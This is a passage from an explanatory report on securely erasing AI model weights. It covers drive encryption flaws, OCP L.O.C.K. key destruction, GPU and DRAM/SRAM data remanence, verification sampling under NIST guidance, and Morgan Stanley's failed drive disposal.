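A contact at Samsung told the researchers that later drives, starting with the 850 EVO, keep the keys at a fixed physical address. One kind of key change made the X600 wipe old versions of its key file, but a password change did not, so someone who knew the old password could still recover the data.

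Meijer and van Gastel blame the mistakes on the complexity of the Opal standard and the lack of a reference implementation, which left each manufacturer to design its own. Compliance tests didn't catch the mistakes because the tests check only how a drive responds to commands. Current drives may be much better, but few owners could repeat this kind of analysis on the models they buy.

### L.O.C.K. and keys held in fuses

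Cloud companies distrust drive encryption and destroy used drives by default, according to OCP (2025). OCP is the Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators and manufacturers share hardware designs. Its specification for L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) cites the Dutch study as a reason for the distrust. L.O.C.K. is meant to make key destruction reliable enough that used drives can leave the building without being destroyed. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), who presented the project at a storage conference, complained that manufacturers' implementations vary in quality, that auditing them is "a chore" and that fixing them after deployment is "herculean".

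L.O.C.K. moves control of the media keys from the drive's firmware to a separate block of circuitry, built on an open design called Caliptra, which creates the keys and loads them into the encryption circuit. The firmware can request that a key be loaded but can never read it. OCP assumes an attacker with the resources of a nation state, who can steal a drive, take it apart, run any firmware on it and read all the design documents.

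Every media key depends on two root keys, and destroying either one erases the whole drive. The firmware keeps the "soft" root key in flash. The "hard" one comes from a random seed stored in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that change permanently when the chip blows them. A full erasure goes as follows:

1. The firmware erases the soft key from flash.
2. It blows every fuse in the slot that holds the seed, so that every bit has the same value.
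3. The drive restarts and refuses to load media keys until it has new root keys.

A stale copy of the soft key that survives in flash is useless without the hard key. OCP considers it "highly difficult" to recover a secret from blown fuses, which is a reasonable claim but doesn't mean recovery is impossible.

A drive has only 4 to 16 fuse slots, and each hard erasure uses one. Once all are used, the owner can permanently switch the drive to a mode in which the hard key can't be erased, and erasure again depends on flash. A cloud provider would probably save the fuses for drives that are about to leave the building and erase the soft key between customers.

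L.O.C.K. could also help a developer whose weights are on a partner's hardware. It can tie a drive's media key to access keys that other parties hold and that the drive never stores permanently. If the developer held one of these access keys and destroyed every copy of it when the licence ended, the partner could no longer unlock that drive. Any copies of the weights that the partner had made elsewhere would be unaffected.

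L.O.C.K. still relies on the manufacturer's firmware to erase the soft key when asked and to clear old keys from the encryption circuit, which each manufacturer designs for itself. For this reason, OCP expects an independent review of every product. The drive can also sign a statement about the state of its root keys (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025, *OCP LOCK Integration*), but relying on that signature means trusting the circuitry that produces it.

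OCP dates version 1.0 of the specification to September 2025, although the abstract for an October talk, Open Source Firmware Conference's *OCP L.O.C.K* (2025), still referred to "progress towards a 1.0 release". Microsoft developed the design with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts open-source chip designs, has released the circuit code for Caliptra 2.1, including L.O.C.K. Google and Microsoft have committed to the design for their storage products. Manufacturers still have to make chips from the code and build them into drives, so a buyer should ask whether a particular model includes L.O.C.K.

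### Keys in cloud storage

Destroying a key may be the customer's only way to purge weights from an object storage service. Such a service typically encrypts each object with its own data key, which acts as the media key, and wraps the data key with a master key. How much the customer can do depends on who holds the master key.

If the provider holds the encryption key, the customer can delete the object but must trust the provider to destroy the keys. Many customers instead control a master key inside the provider's key management service and can order its deletion, though the provider's machines carry out the order. Some services also accept a master key kept on the customer's own equipment. The customer can then destroy that key directly, but the provider's servers still handle unwrapped data keys whenever they read the weights.

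The safest arrangement is for the customer to encrypt the weights before uploading them, because the provider then never has a usable key. But the customer becomes responsible for every copy of the key, and servers still need to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Cloud providers delay the deletion of a master key because a customer who deleted one by accident would permanently lose the data it protects. Amazon's service has long required a wait of 7 to 30 days, and Microsoft's Azure Key Vault can keep a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days, though both companies may change these limits. During Amazon's waiting period nobody can use the key, but an administrator, or a thief using the administrator's account, can cancel the deletion. If a company schedules deletion on 1 March with a 30-day wait, it shouldn't describe the weights as erased before 31 March.

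Even then, the customer has to trust that the service encrypted the weights before writing them, that no server kept a data key, and that the provider's own backups of the master key are gone. The customer can't check these points directly, though a contract can cover them and an auditor can examine the provider's procedures.

In the final Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard clarify when using externally managed keys is "potentially acceptable". This matters for weights because large organisations rarely keep their only key inside one drive. The wording doesn't approve all keys held by a cloud provider. In the draft, acceptance depends on the owner's confidence in how the outside keys were stored and managed, and a customer who knows nothing about the provider's backups has little basis for that confidence.

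Customers also need to decide what each key will protect before they upload anything. If one master key protects ten models, destroying it erases all ten. A developer who may have to withdraw a single model, or end a single partner's access, needs a separate key for each model or partner.

### An erasure that nobody can see

The main objection to cryptographic erasure is that the encrypted weights remain on the medium, and no reading of the drive can show that the key is gone. Even a laboratory that opens the chips finds the same random-looking data whether the key was destroyed or survives on a backup tape. If the owner reads the drive through its normal interface and the old files no longer appear, that shows only that the drive now uses a different key. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept this limit and base their assurance on checking the design and the handling of keys instead.

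The objection is serious, but the alternatives also have weaknesses. Overwriting is slow and can miss spare and retired areas of the drive. Cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second and covers those areas too, if the drive encrypted them from the start. That speed could matter a great deal if a company had to abandon a data centre quickly. The drive's own block erase has similar coverage, but it also requires the owner to trust the manufacturer's firmware.

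Cryptographic erasure also works on a failed drive if the key encryption key is stored outside it. The owner can destroy that key and return the drive under warranty without sending the drive any commands. The owner must have set up the encryption before storing the weights, and the media key must depend on the outside key, which it did not on several of the drives in the Dutch study.

If a drive still works, its owner can combine cryptographic erasure with other methods. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest, for example, using it at the user's desk before the drive travels to a sanitisation facility. For weights, it is sensible to destroy the key first and then run the block erase offered by NVMe Sanitize. Both commands depend on the same firmware, however, so one bug could defeat both. An owner can reduce that risk by also encrypting the weights in software, with a key that is never sent to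 the drive. A thief would then need that key even if the drive had every flaw that Meijer and van Gastel found.

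## What remains in memory chips and accelerators?

Destroying a drive's encryption key doesn't stop a model that is already running. If the company in the earlier example erased every drive it owns, its 800 accelerators would still hold a hundred complete copies of the 1 TB model in working memory.

Those sets are normally unencrypted. An accelerator runs a model mostly by multiplying the weights by numbers that represent the input, and its arithmetic circuits need the real values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. Encryption can protect the weights on the drive and on their way to the accelerator, and some server processors also encrypt host memory, but that protection ends inside the accelerator. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable state attackers,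 calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's memory because data there are unencrypted during computation.

Nearly all the weights are in high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM, the same kind of chip a computer uses for its ordinary working memory, placed next to the processor. The processor contains a much smaller amount of faster memory, called SRAM, for the piece of the model it is working on. Both kinds need power to keep their contents. Weights can still leak if the next user gets an accelerator that has stayed on without being cleared, or if traces in the chips remain after the power is cut.

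### Memory that the next user can read

When a program finishes with a region of memory, the system usually just marks the region as free, much as a file system does with a deleted file. If the driver doesn't clear the region before giving it to another program, that program can read whatever the first one left there.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) documents a leak of this kind in graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the leak in local memory, a small area of SRAM that each of a GPU's compute units uses as scratch space. On the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, it adds up to

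84 compute units × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 MB

The company ran one program that left a recognisable value in local memory and another that looked for it. It tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google then reported the leak on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the Intel hardware the company tested returned only zeros.

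Trail of Bits then spied on a language model with seven billion parameters. Each of its 33 or so layers left up to 5.5 MB behind. This added up to about 181 MB per query, including about 80 MB of weights. The whole model takes up about 4.4 GB at five bits per parameter, so a query exposed less than 2% of it. That was enough to identify the model as a public one. An attacker could then download the rest of the weights, which they could not do if the weights were secret, and reconstruct the victim's conversation.

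In principle, an attacker could listen to many queries and collect different fragments. Collecting the whole 1 TB model would take at least 12,500 queries at 80 MB each. The attacker would probably need far more, and might never get all of it, because the same fragments are likely to keep turning up.

The attack also needs the victim's model to be running. After the model stops, local memory on that card can hold at most 5.5 MB of leftovers, whereas the main memory of each accelerator in the example holds 125 GB, so a failure to clear main memory would be much worse. Such a failure has happened before. The paper version, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), cites earlier academic work in which NVIDIA GPUs leaked data between programs through several kinds of memory, including in virtualised environments. Trail of Bits suggests that this earlier research may explain why it found no leak on NVIDIA's devices.

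By January 2024, the vendors had fixed part of the problem. Apple said its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked when Trail of Bits retested it. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. AMD planned mitigations for March 2024 but did not intend to enable them by default, SecurityWeek reported, so owners of AMD hardware need to check the setting as well as the driver version.

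A driver can also clear memory too late. One family of open-source drivers for AMD GPUs already wiped local memory after each job, but as a separate job, so an attacker's program could get into the queue between the two and read the memory before the wipe. If programmers add their own clearing instructions, the compiler may delete those instructions as useless because the program never reads the zeros.

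Trail of Bits thought many cloud systems were probably safe, since providers rarely let customers share a GPU, but it found no conclusive evidence. It did see the leak on multi-user Linux servers, even between containers, which are supposed to keep programs apart. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, says the researchers believe the flaw may affect many machine-learning systems, both in data centres and in small devices.

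### What a reset should clear

Clearing an accelerator's main memory is easier than clearing a flash drive, because DRAM overwrites data in place. High-bandwidth memory can realistically write 3 TB per second, so zeroing 125 GB takes about 0.04 seconds. A customer's own overwrite may miss regions reserved by the driver and faulty rows that the accelerator has swapped for spares. A vendor reset designed to clear memory should reach more of the memory.

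Many recent accelerators have a confidential-computing mode, which uses hardware to isolate a customer's program from whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA has said that on its H100, this mode scrubs memory when the operator resets the accelerator between customers. Vendors' promises differ and may change with the firmware. A customer should ask for a written statement of the exact accelerator model and mode, the memories that a reset clears (main memory, caches, local memory and registers), and whether they are also cleared after a crash. It also matters who can skip the reset. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the server's main processor, so the accelerator doesn't enforce it alone.

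In 2024 Trail of Bits knew of no common specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and no portable test for simple leaks. A large buyer can make up for some of this with its own tests. Thiergart and colleagues propose that organisations examine a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory. In the same session, testers could fill an accelerator's memory with a known pattern, reset the device and check whether any of the pattern remains.

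### DRAM after the power goes off

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. Without power the refreshing stops, and each cell drifts to a resting value of 0 or 1 that depends on its wiring.

DRAM's official refresh interval is only milliseconds long, but most cells hold their data much longer without a refresh. The firmware company 3mdeb explains in *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024) that manufacturers set the interval so that no cell fails even at the highest permitted temperature and speed. An attacker doesn't need every cell to keep its data.

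In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how long computer memory keeps data after losing power. They filled the memory of six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with a random-looking pattern, cut the power for varying times and counted the wrong bits. Completely decayed memory has about 50% of its bits wrong, because half of them match the pattern by chance. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) gives more recent figures for DDR4 and DDR5, the two latest generations of memory module for ordinary computers.

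| Memory | Temperature | Time without power or refresh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers from 1999 to 2007 | 25.5 to 44.1 °C | 2.5 to 35 s | Complete loss, at a speed that depended on the computer |
| Four of those computers | −50 °C | 60 s | At least 99.9% of bits still correct |
| The same four | −50 °C | 10 min | Typically under 1% of bits wrong |
| One module from 1999 | −196 °C | 60 min | 0.17% of bits wrong |
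| Most DDR4 and DDR5 modules | Room temperature | Under 10 s | Recovery of useful data unlikely |
| One unusually slow module | Room temperature | 2 min | Enough decay for 3mdeb to consider it safe |

The 35 seconds is an average for the slowest computer, and data can last longer. In other results from *Lest We Remember*, the 1999 machine had only 41% of its bits wrong after a minute at its operating temperature. Newer, denser memory generally decayed faster in these tests, and 3mdeb's results fit that trend. Halderman and colleagues warned that the trend might not continue, because manufacturers also want cells that hold their charge longer, which saves power.

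Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES encryption key with 10% of its bits decayed, because programs also keep values derived from the key in memory. This is a risk for owners who encrypt their drives in software, because the key remains in host memory while the server runs and for some seconds after it stops, even if they have destroyed every stored copy.

Weights contain no such extra values, but a model may not need them. If 0.1% of bits are wrong, the chance that a one-byte parameter is entirely right is

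0.999⁸ ≈ 99.2%

An attacker would then have a model with slightly less than 1% of its parameters damaged. Some errors would be severe, because one wrong bit can turn a small number into an enormous one, but a program could find and remove the most extreme values. The copy would probably keep much of the model's ability. An attacker who reached a running server and cooled its memory before cutting the power could therefore get something valuable.

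Neither Halderman and colleagues nor 3mdeb tested high-bandwidth memory, so their figures apply to it only by analogy. It uses the same kind of cell, and accelerators run hot, which makes charge leak faster. The stacks also share a package with the processor, so an attacker can't unplug them and move them to another machine, as Halderman and colleagues did with ordinary modules. The attacker would more likely have to restart the accelerator and read its memory before anything cleared it. Many servers make that difficult. Halderman and colleagues found that computers with error-correcting memory, mainly servers and high-end desktops, wiped it at start-up and offered no way to turn the wipe off. High-bandwidth memory is therefore probably no worse than DDR5, but a measurement would be better evidence, and a vendor could easily make one.

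The uncertainty hardly matters when an accelerator is retired as planned, because it spends days without power at ordinary temperatures on its way to a reseller, many times longer than the two minutes that 3mdeb recommends. The main danger is theft or seizure of a machine that is still running.

### Machines that are only partly off

The waiting time starts when the memory loses power, which may be later than when the server appears to be off. A server that has shut down but is still plugged in supplies standby power to its management controller, a small computer that lets administrators operate the server remotely. Some host memory modules have a battery or flash backup that preserves their contents through a power cut.

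Chips also divide their power among separate areas, and *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack that exploits this to take secrets from on-chip memory. The defence is to disconnect the whole machine from power, which helps only if it is done before an attacker reaches the machine.

Clearing memory at start-up also works only if the attacker starts the chip. *Chypothermia* (2026) concerns contents that a chip retains under extreme cold, and assumes an attacker who reads them from outside by physical measurement, without running code on the chip. Such an attack needs a laboratory and a chip that still holds the secret. It may be beyond a thief who wants to resell the hardware, but a state could plausibly attempt it.

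### Imprints in SRAM

SRAM loses its contents quickly at normal temperatures, but its transistors can keep a trace of old data. Each cell is a loop of two circuits called inverters, which keep each other in a stable state. At power-on, the faster inverter determines whether the cell starts as a 1 or a 0. If a cell holds the same value for a very long time, one of its transistors ages and slows down, which makes the cell more likely to start with the opposite value. The start-up pattern of an old chip can therefore be a faint, inverted copy of the data it used to hold.

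*Invisible Bits* (2022) used this effect to hide messages. The messages filled over 90% of the memory's capacity and survived normal use of the device or months on a shelf. The imprint fades a little. Slides by one of the researchers (Mahmod, in *Exploring Dual Edges of SRAM Data Remanence in SoCs*) give an error of about 10% after a month, with most of the fading in the first few days.

*UnTrustZone* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2024) used the same effect to extract secrets from inside a chip. Across 13 devices from eight manufacturers, the attack recovered up to 98% of the bits, where guessing would get 50%. On one microcontroller, accuracy rose from 88% after two hours of artificial ageing to 96% after 16. On a more powerful Arm processor, of the kind in a small computer, the attack recovered a key with 93.2% accuracy after 120 hours. Some of the chips wiped their protected memory before giving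 up access to it, but the wipe didn't remove the imprint. Arm published a security advisory about the problem, *SRAM Aging Attacks* (2023).

Those results depend on artificially ageing the chips while the secret is in memory. Mahmod and Hicks raised heat and voltage together, which sped up ageing by a factor of more than 100 million. Raised heat at normal voltage made almost no difference over the same hours, and they say ordinary use takes decades to leave a readable imprint. If an owner clears an accelerator before giving it away, an attacker can't use accelerated ageing to recover the weights and has only the imprint from ordinary use to work with.

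Other researchers have tried to read imprints from chips after the data were gone. *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) recovered part of an image from ordinary SRAM chips after as little as four hours of accelerated ageing at 85 °C, but the method required a record of how each chip started up when new. *Unlocking Hidden Secrets* (Tisha, Odom and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by ageing the used chips for another 12 hours, until the imprint disappeared, and comparing the start-up patterns before and after. It recovered 21% of the image from one memory segment, 56% from four segments with the same contents, and 99% from 32.

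The improvement from combining copies is a concern for anyone who runs a model on many machines. In the example, each eighth of the model is held on a hundred accelerators, so a buyer of the whole retired fleet could have a hundred copies of each eighth to compare. But Tisha and colleagues also used artificial ageing to create the imprint, and they kept their image in the same cells throughout.

Weights in most accelerators don't stay in the same SRAM cells. They remain in DRAM and pass through SRAM in small pieces. Suppose an accelerator has 100 MB of SRAM and reads all its 125 GB of weights 20 times a second:

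125 GB ÷ 100 MB = 1,250 refills per pass

1,250 × 20 = 25,000 refills per second

Each piece of the model stays in the chip's memory for about 40 microseconds before another replaces it. Over months of service, a memory cell holds billions of different values, and the 1s and 0s age its two sides to a similar degree. Any imprint would be an average of the whole model and everything else the chip had processed.

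The argument is weaker for chips designed to keep weights in SRAM permanently, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, because a weight could occupy the same cells for as long as the owner ran the same model. The slow pace of natural ageing still protects the weight, but none of the 13 devices in *UnTrustZone* was an AI accelerator, so there is little direct evidence for these chips. Owners could reduce the risk by periodically moving the weights to different cells. Encryption keys need similar care on any chip, because they are small and may stay in one place for years.

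Weights can also stay at the same DRAM addresses for weeks, which might age the DRAM in the same way. Peter Gutmann has examined this "burn-in" in semiconductor memory, and Halderman and colleagues cite his advice not to keep a key in one location for more than several minutes. The SRAM results are little guide to the size of the effect in DRAM, because a DRAM cell lacks the pair of inverters that determines an SRAM cell's start-up value. For a company that has cleared its accelerators and left them unpowered, burn-in is a much smaller worry than a forgotten drive that still holds the weights.

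### Parts that keep data without power

A retired server has permanent storage besides its drives. Flash chips on the main board hold start-up code and settings, and the management controller has its own flash, which often holds logs and network passwords. Each accelerator board has a flash chip for its firmware and usually a smaller memory for serial numbers and fault records. Network cards with their own processors can have tens of gigabytes of flash, enough for several pieces of a split weight file.

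Most of these parts are too small to hold much of the model. A 32 MB firmware chip could hold 32 million one-byte parameters, about 0.003% of the 1 TB model, and the server doesn't need to write weights there. But the same chip could hold a million 256-bit keys. A storage password or access key in the management controller could let a buyer reach a complete copy of the weights elsewhere.

Many manufacturers publish a statement of volatility for each server model. It lists every memory component, its size and purpose, whether it keeps data without power, whether a user or the operating system can write to it, and how to clear it. For example, a useful entry for the management controller's flash would include the fact that it holds logs and settings, and the command that resets them.

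The statement describes the product as the manufacturer designed it. It won't cover a network card added later, and a server's statement may not cover accelerators from another company, so the owner needs a statement for each. It also can't show that a particular machine was built to that design. If a vendor won't say what a component stores, the cautious choice is to remove or destroy it.

A returned accelerator goes back to the people who know its design best. They may have diagnostic commands that customers never see, and they may pass the board to a subcontractor. Thiergart and colleagues observe that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, so confidential-computing modes don't remove this risk. Their draft describes an opponent with up to $1 billion and years to spend it. An owner worried about such an opponent can't treat a vendor's isolation feature as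 evidence that a board is safe to hand over, although even that opponent would find very little on a board with no weights left in it.

### Powering down and returning an accelerator

A sound procedure clears the memory while the machine still works, then lets the loss of power deal with whatever the clearing missed:

1. Take the server out of the system that assigns work to it. Otherwise that system may restart the model and load the weights again.
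2. Stop the model, overwrite host and accelerator memory as far as the software allows, and run the reset that the vendor documents as clearing memory. Record the firmware and driver versions, since the vendor's promise may apply only to some of them.
3. Sanitise the local drives, so that nothing in the server can put the weights back.
4. Shut the server down, unplug it and disconnect any backup batteries.
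5. Keep it under guard at room temperature. 3mdeb's two minutes are a minimum, and an hour costs almost nothing.
6. Go through the statement of volatility for the server and for each added card. Clear or remove every part that keeps data, and cancel any password or access key that the machine held.
7. Match the serial numbers against the inventory before anything leaves the building.

Until its memory has been without power long enough for the weights to fade, a machine should have the same protection as one that is running the model.

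A failed accelerator may not be able to run a reset. This is less serious than with a failed drive, because the accelerator's DRAM will lose the weights if the owner leaves it unplugged for an hour. The return contract should still specify who may examine the board and whether the vendor may resell it. Some owners may prefer to pay for a contract that lets them keep failed boards, especially if those boards store the weights in SRAM.

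## How is an erasure checked?

An owner can't directly observe weights being erased from a chip, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as logs, test reads, fragments and paperwork. Each kind has gaps, and some of the most reassuring documents provide little evidence of whether the data is gone.

### Verification and validation

In the draft of NIST's guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard split the checking into two steps. In verification, someone inspects the outcome of the sanitisation technique to see whether it completed successfully. In validation, the organisation decides whether the technique sanitised the target data well enough, given how sensitive the data are, and then accepts the remaining risk or rejects the result. If it rejects the result, it must try another technique or move to a stronger method, for example from clear to purge. According to Blancco, the final text keeps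 this distinction, and organisations are expected to carry out both steps.

An erasure can pass verification and still fail validation. The draft gives the example of a shredder that cuts up an optical disc and leaves pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows. The machine finished its run without a fault, so the erasure passes verification. It fails validation because the pieces are too big. (The right limit depends on the attacker the owner has in mind.)

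Similarly, degaussing a flash drive, or overwriting one that has spare capacity, can run perfectly and still leave the weights in the chips. Chandramouli and Hibbard also tell organisations to question a result if unqualified staff did the work, the equipment was badly calibrated, or a drive seems to work normally but has lost access to part of its storage. The completion log could look the same in all these cases.

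### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Completion status and error log | The command finished and the drive reported no fault | Whether the firmware really erased the data |
| Reading back through the host interface | The addresses no longer return the weights | What is in spare or retired areas |
| Chip-level inspection of a sample | What the chips in those drives hold | The state of other drives, or whether a key to encrypted data survives elsewhere |
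| Inspection of debris | The size of the pieces | Which drives the pieces came from |
| Periodic equipment tests | The machine worked on the day of the test | Whether it worked on a particular drive between tests |
| Vendor assurance | How the manufacturer designed and tested the command | Whether this particular drive behaved as designed |

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend checking a tool's completion status along with any errors, anomalies and signs of poor drive health. They also suggest asking the manufacturer how long each erase command should take, which the owner can easily compare with the logged time. If the manufacturer estimates two minutes for a block erase and the logged time is a tenth of a second, the drive may have only changed its encryption key, or done nothing.

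Chip-level inspection is the only evidence in the table that covers the areas hidden from the interface. A laboratory usually has to take the drive apart, so an owner can afford to inspect only a sample. The sample size depends on the kind of fault. A firmware bug that affects every drive of one model should show up in the first drive or two. A fault that strikes drives individually is much harder to catch. If 5% of a large fleet still holds data, the chance that ten inspected drives include at least one of them is

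1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The owner would have to open 59 drives to reach 95%.

The largest piece of debris matters more than the average size, so an inspector should search the shredded material for whole flash chips. The inspector should also record serial numbers before shredding starts, since nobody can read them afterwards.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which the draft quotes, calls for periodic tests of sanitisation equipment. Shredder blades wear down and degaussers can weaken. If a shredder passes its test in March and fails in April, every drive shredded in between is in doubt, which is about 200 drives at 50 a week. An organisation that keeps the debris until the next successful test can put it through a better machine after a failed one.

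Manufacturers' assurances fill some of the remaining gaps. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise buyers to ask manufacturers which areas each erase command skips and to request the results of any validation testing. They concede that it may be "difficult or impossible" for users to know how a drive carries out a command. Test results from an independent laboratory are therefore stronger evidence than a manufacturer's own statement, provided they cover the same model and firmware version.

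### How many blocks to read

A tester can read a random sample of blocks instead of the whole drive. Suppose a fraction *f* of the readable blocks still holds old data. Each random read misses that data with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* reads find at least one old block is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a residue of 0.1% and 3,000 reads:

P = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On 1 TB of storage, a 0.1% residue is 1 GB, enough to hold a billion one-byte parameters. The 3,000 reads, at 4,096 bytes each, cover only about 12 MB. They take about half a minute on a hard disk at 100 random reads per second, and far less on flash.

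For small residues, 95% confidence takes roughly 3 ÷ *f* reads. Finding a residue of one block in a million therefore takes about three million reads, or more than eight hours on the same hard disk. Reading an 8 TB disk from start to finish takes about nine hours, so a tester looking for a residue that small might as well read the whole disk.

Leftover data are often clustered, because a missed file tends to occupy neighbouring addresses. The formula still holds if the tester chooses positions at random, but a tool that always reads the first 3,000 blocks could miss the same file every time. DestructData, a data-destruction vendor, therefore lists new pseudorandom locations for each test among the key elements of verification.

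The tester must also recognise old data. Any nonzero value is suspicious after an overwrite with zeros. But the drive should return noise after a random overwrite or a cryptographic erasure, and model weights can look a lot like noise. To tell them apart, the owner could compute a 32-byte fingerprint of each 4,096-byte block before erasing the file, and later compare the samples' fingerprints with that list. The 1 TB model has about 244 million blocks, so the list would take up 7.8 GB, and nobody could rebuild the weights from it.

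Sampling has no power at all over data that the interface can't reach. If the whole residue lies in spare or retired areas, *f* is zero among the readable blocks, and

P = 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

for any number of reads. On the draft's example drive, a tester could read every address, find only zeros, and still miss up to 124 GB of weights.

### Why NIST stopped asking for routine sampling

NIST used to expect more reading back of erased media. *NIST Special Publication 800-88 Revision 1, Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte, 2015) summarised the previous revision, which recommended verification after every sanitisation and a further check on a representative sample. If possible, people who had taken no part in the erasure were to do the sampling. In wording that DestructData quotes, the second check also uses a tool from a different developer. These precautions make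 sense because a person who misunderstands a command will probably misread its result too, and a faulty tool may report a failed erasure as successful.

In the 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard call elaborate sampling after clear or purge unnecessary unless the organisation explicitly requires it. Revision 2 also uses "validation" for what Regenscheid and colleagues gave as the goal of verification, ensuring that the data had been effectively sanitised. "Verified" may therefore mean more on an old certificate than on a new one. The draft keeps some of the old practice, since its list of certificate details still gives "full" and "quick sampling" as examples of a verification method.

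The draft says little about why it makes the change, but it mentions that an erased drive may be unusable until somebody restores its software and settings, which limits further inspection. The arithmetic above is a stronger reason. Reading back can't reach the places where an overwrite is most likely to leave data on flash, and some drives return made-up zeros after an erase command. Reading thousands of clean drives from end to end therefore takes a lot of time, produces weak evidence, and may give people false confidence.

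Sampling is useful because it catches cruder mistakes with few reads. A technician may skip a drive, or a script may erase the wrong device or send a code that does nothing. If an 8 TB drive still holds the whole 1 TB model, *f* is 12.5%, and 23 random reads will find part of the model with 95% probability. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested in 2011 reported a successful erasure while all its data remained intact, and almost any read would have revealed the failure.

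NIST's new default is reasonable for most organisations, but an owner of valuable weights should use the draft's exception and require a few thousand random reads on every drive that still responds. A second person should do these reads with a second tool. Inspecting the chips in a few drives of each drive model can then cover the hidden areas.

SERI's *quality controls for data sanitization*, guidance for electronics recyclers, tells a facility that finds leftover data in a sampled drive to look for the root cause and increase its sampling until the results show that the correction works. If the drives held model weights, the owner should also hold back every drive that has gone through the same process since the last sample that passed.

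### What a certificate records

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each sanitised item, on paper or in a database. When complete, it should record at least:

- the manufacturer, model, serial number and any property number
- the type of medium and the user or computer it came from
- the sanitisation method and technique, and the tool with its version
- how somebody verified the result
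- where the item will go next, if known
- the name, position and contact details of whoever verified and validated the result, with the date, location and a signature.

An organisation may add to the certificate the item's confidentiality level before and after erasure, and details of any backups, including their location. For weights, the backup entry should be compulsory, because a backup is another copy of the model. Scanning a drive's bar codes into a tracking program avoids most transcription errors. The draft allows organisations to skip certificates for large numbers of items with very low confidentiality.

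Each certificate covers one item, so drives can still be unaccounted for even when every certificate is on file. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if tracking breaks down elsewhere, the records show only that specific media were sanitised, not whether the organisation is sanitising everything it has used. They advise recording each item when it enters the organisation, when it leaves the place where it was last used, and when it arrives for sanitisation. These entries are the core of a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held the item and when.

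Suppose the company in the earlier example retires its hundred servers, each with one local drive, and receives a hundred flawless certificates. If technicians replaced six failed drives over the years, 106 drives have held the model, but nothing in the certificates shows that the six failed drives exist. The company would notice them only by comparing the certificates with its purchase and repair records.

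### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm closed two data centres in 2016 and hired a moving company with no experience of data destruction to clear them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) describes what went wrong. The movers handled about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but the load included about 1,000 hard drives in storage arrays. Under the contract, a specialist company was to wipe devices for resale, and Morgan Stanley was to receive inventories and certificates of destruction.

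The movers soon stopped using the specialist and sold unwiped drives to another company, which believed somebody had already wiped them. The buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk of loss. The movers emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Morgan Stanley didn't review them and kept paying for wiping that never happened.

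Other records could have revealed the problem. The specialist had logged each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could read but never monitored, and the entries stopped when the movers changed partners. The contract also entitled Morgan Stanley to 60–70% of the resale money, which it apparently never requested or received. Payments are a useful independent check because a contractor who forges a certificate may not think to make the payment records match.

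Morgan Stanley found out in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of the drives through an online auction and could read the company's data. In June 2021 it obtained another 14 drives from a later buyer, and 13 of them held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of personal data. It never recovered most of the drives. According to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), the failures over five years affected the data of about 15 million customers. Morgan Stanley paid the $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

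The arrays' one natural protection was that they split data across their drives, so anyone trying to read the data needed most of an array's drives, in the right order. Morgan Stanley's own rules therefore warned against shipping several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The movers shipped the cabinets with the drives still in place, and the buyer resold them that way. An owner whose weights are split across an array should separate the drives before shipping them.

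Even honest certificates caused problems. In 2017, the movers supplied one certificate for 61 servers, although Morgan Stanley's rules required an entry for each of the 244 hard drives inside. The serial numbers on the corrected version didn't match Morgan Stanley's inventory, because each drive had several and the two companies had copied different ones. The drives no longer existed, so Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers for help to match the numbers. Agreeing in advance on which number to record would have avoided the mismatch.

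The rules also required random sampling of destroyed backup tapes, but Morgan Stanley sampled none of the roughly 40,000 that the movers handled. Its only evidence that 8,000 of them had been destroyed was an email from the buyer about 18 months later, in which the buyer said it had used a different lot number.

Morgan Stanley did find another loss by comparing records, as NIST recommends. When it checked its inventory of retired devices from branch offices, it could not locate four, and in a wider check in 2021 it found that another 38 were missing. All 42 may have held unencrypted customer data. Reviewing existing certificates could not have revealed these losses, because missing devices have no certificates.

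### What buyers find on second-hand drives

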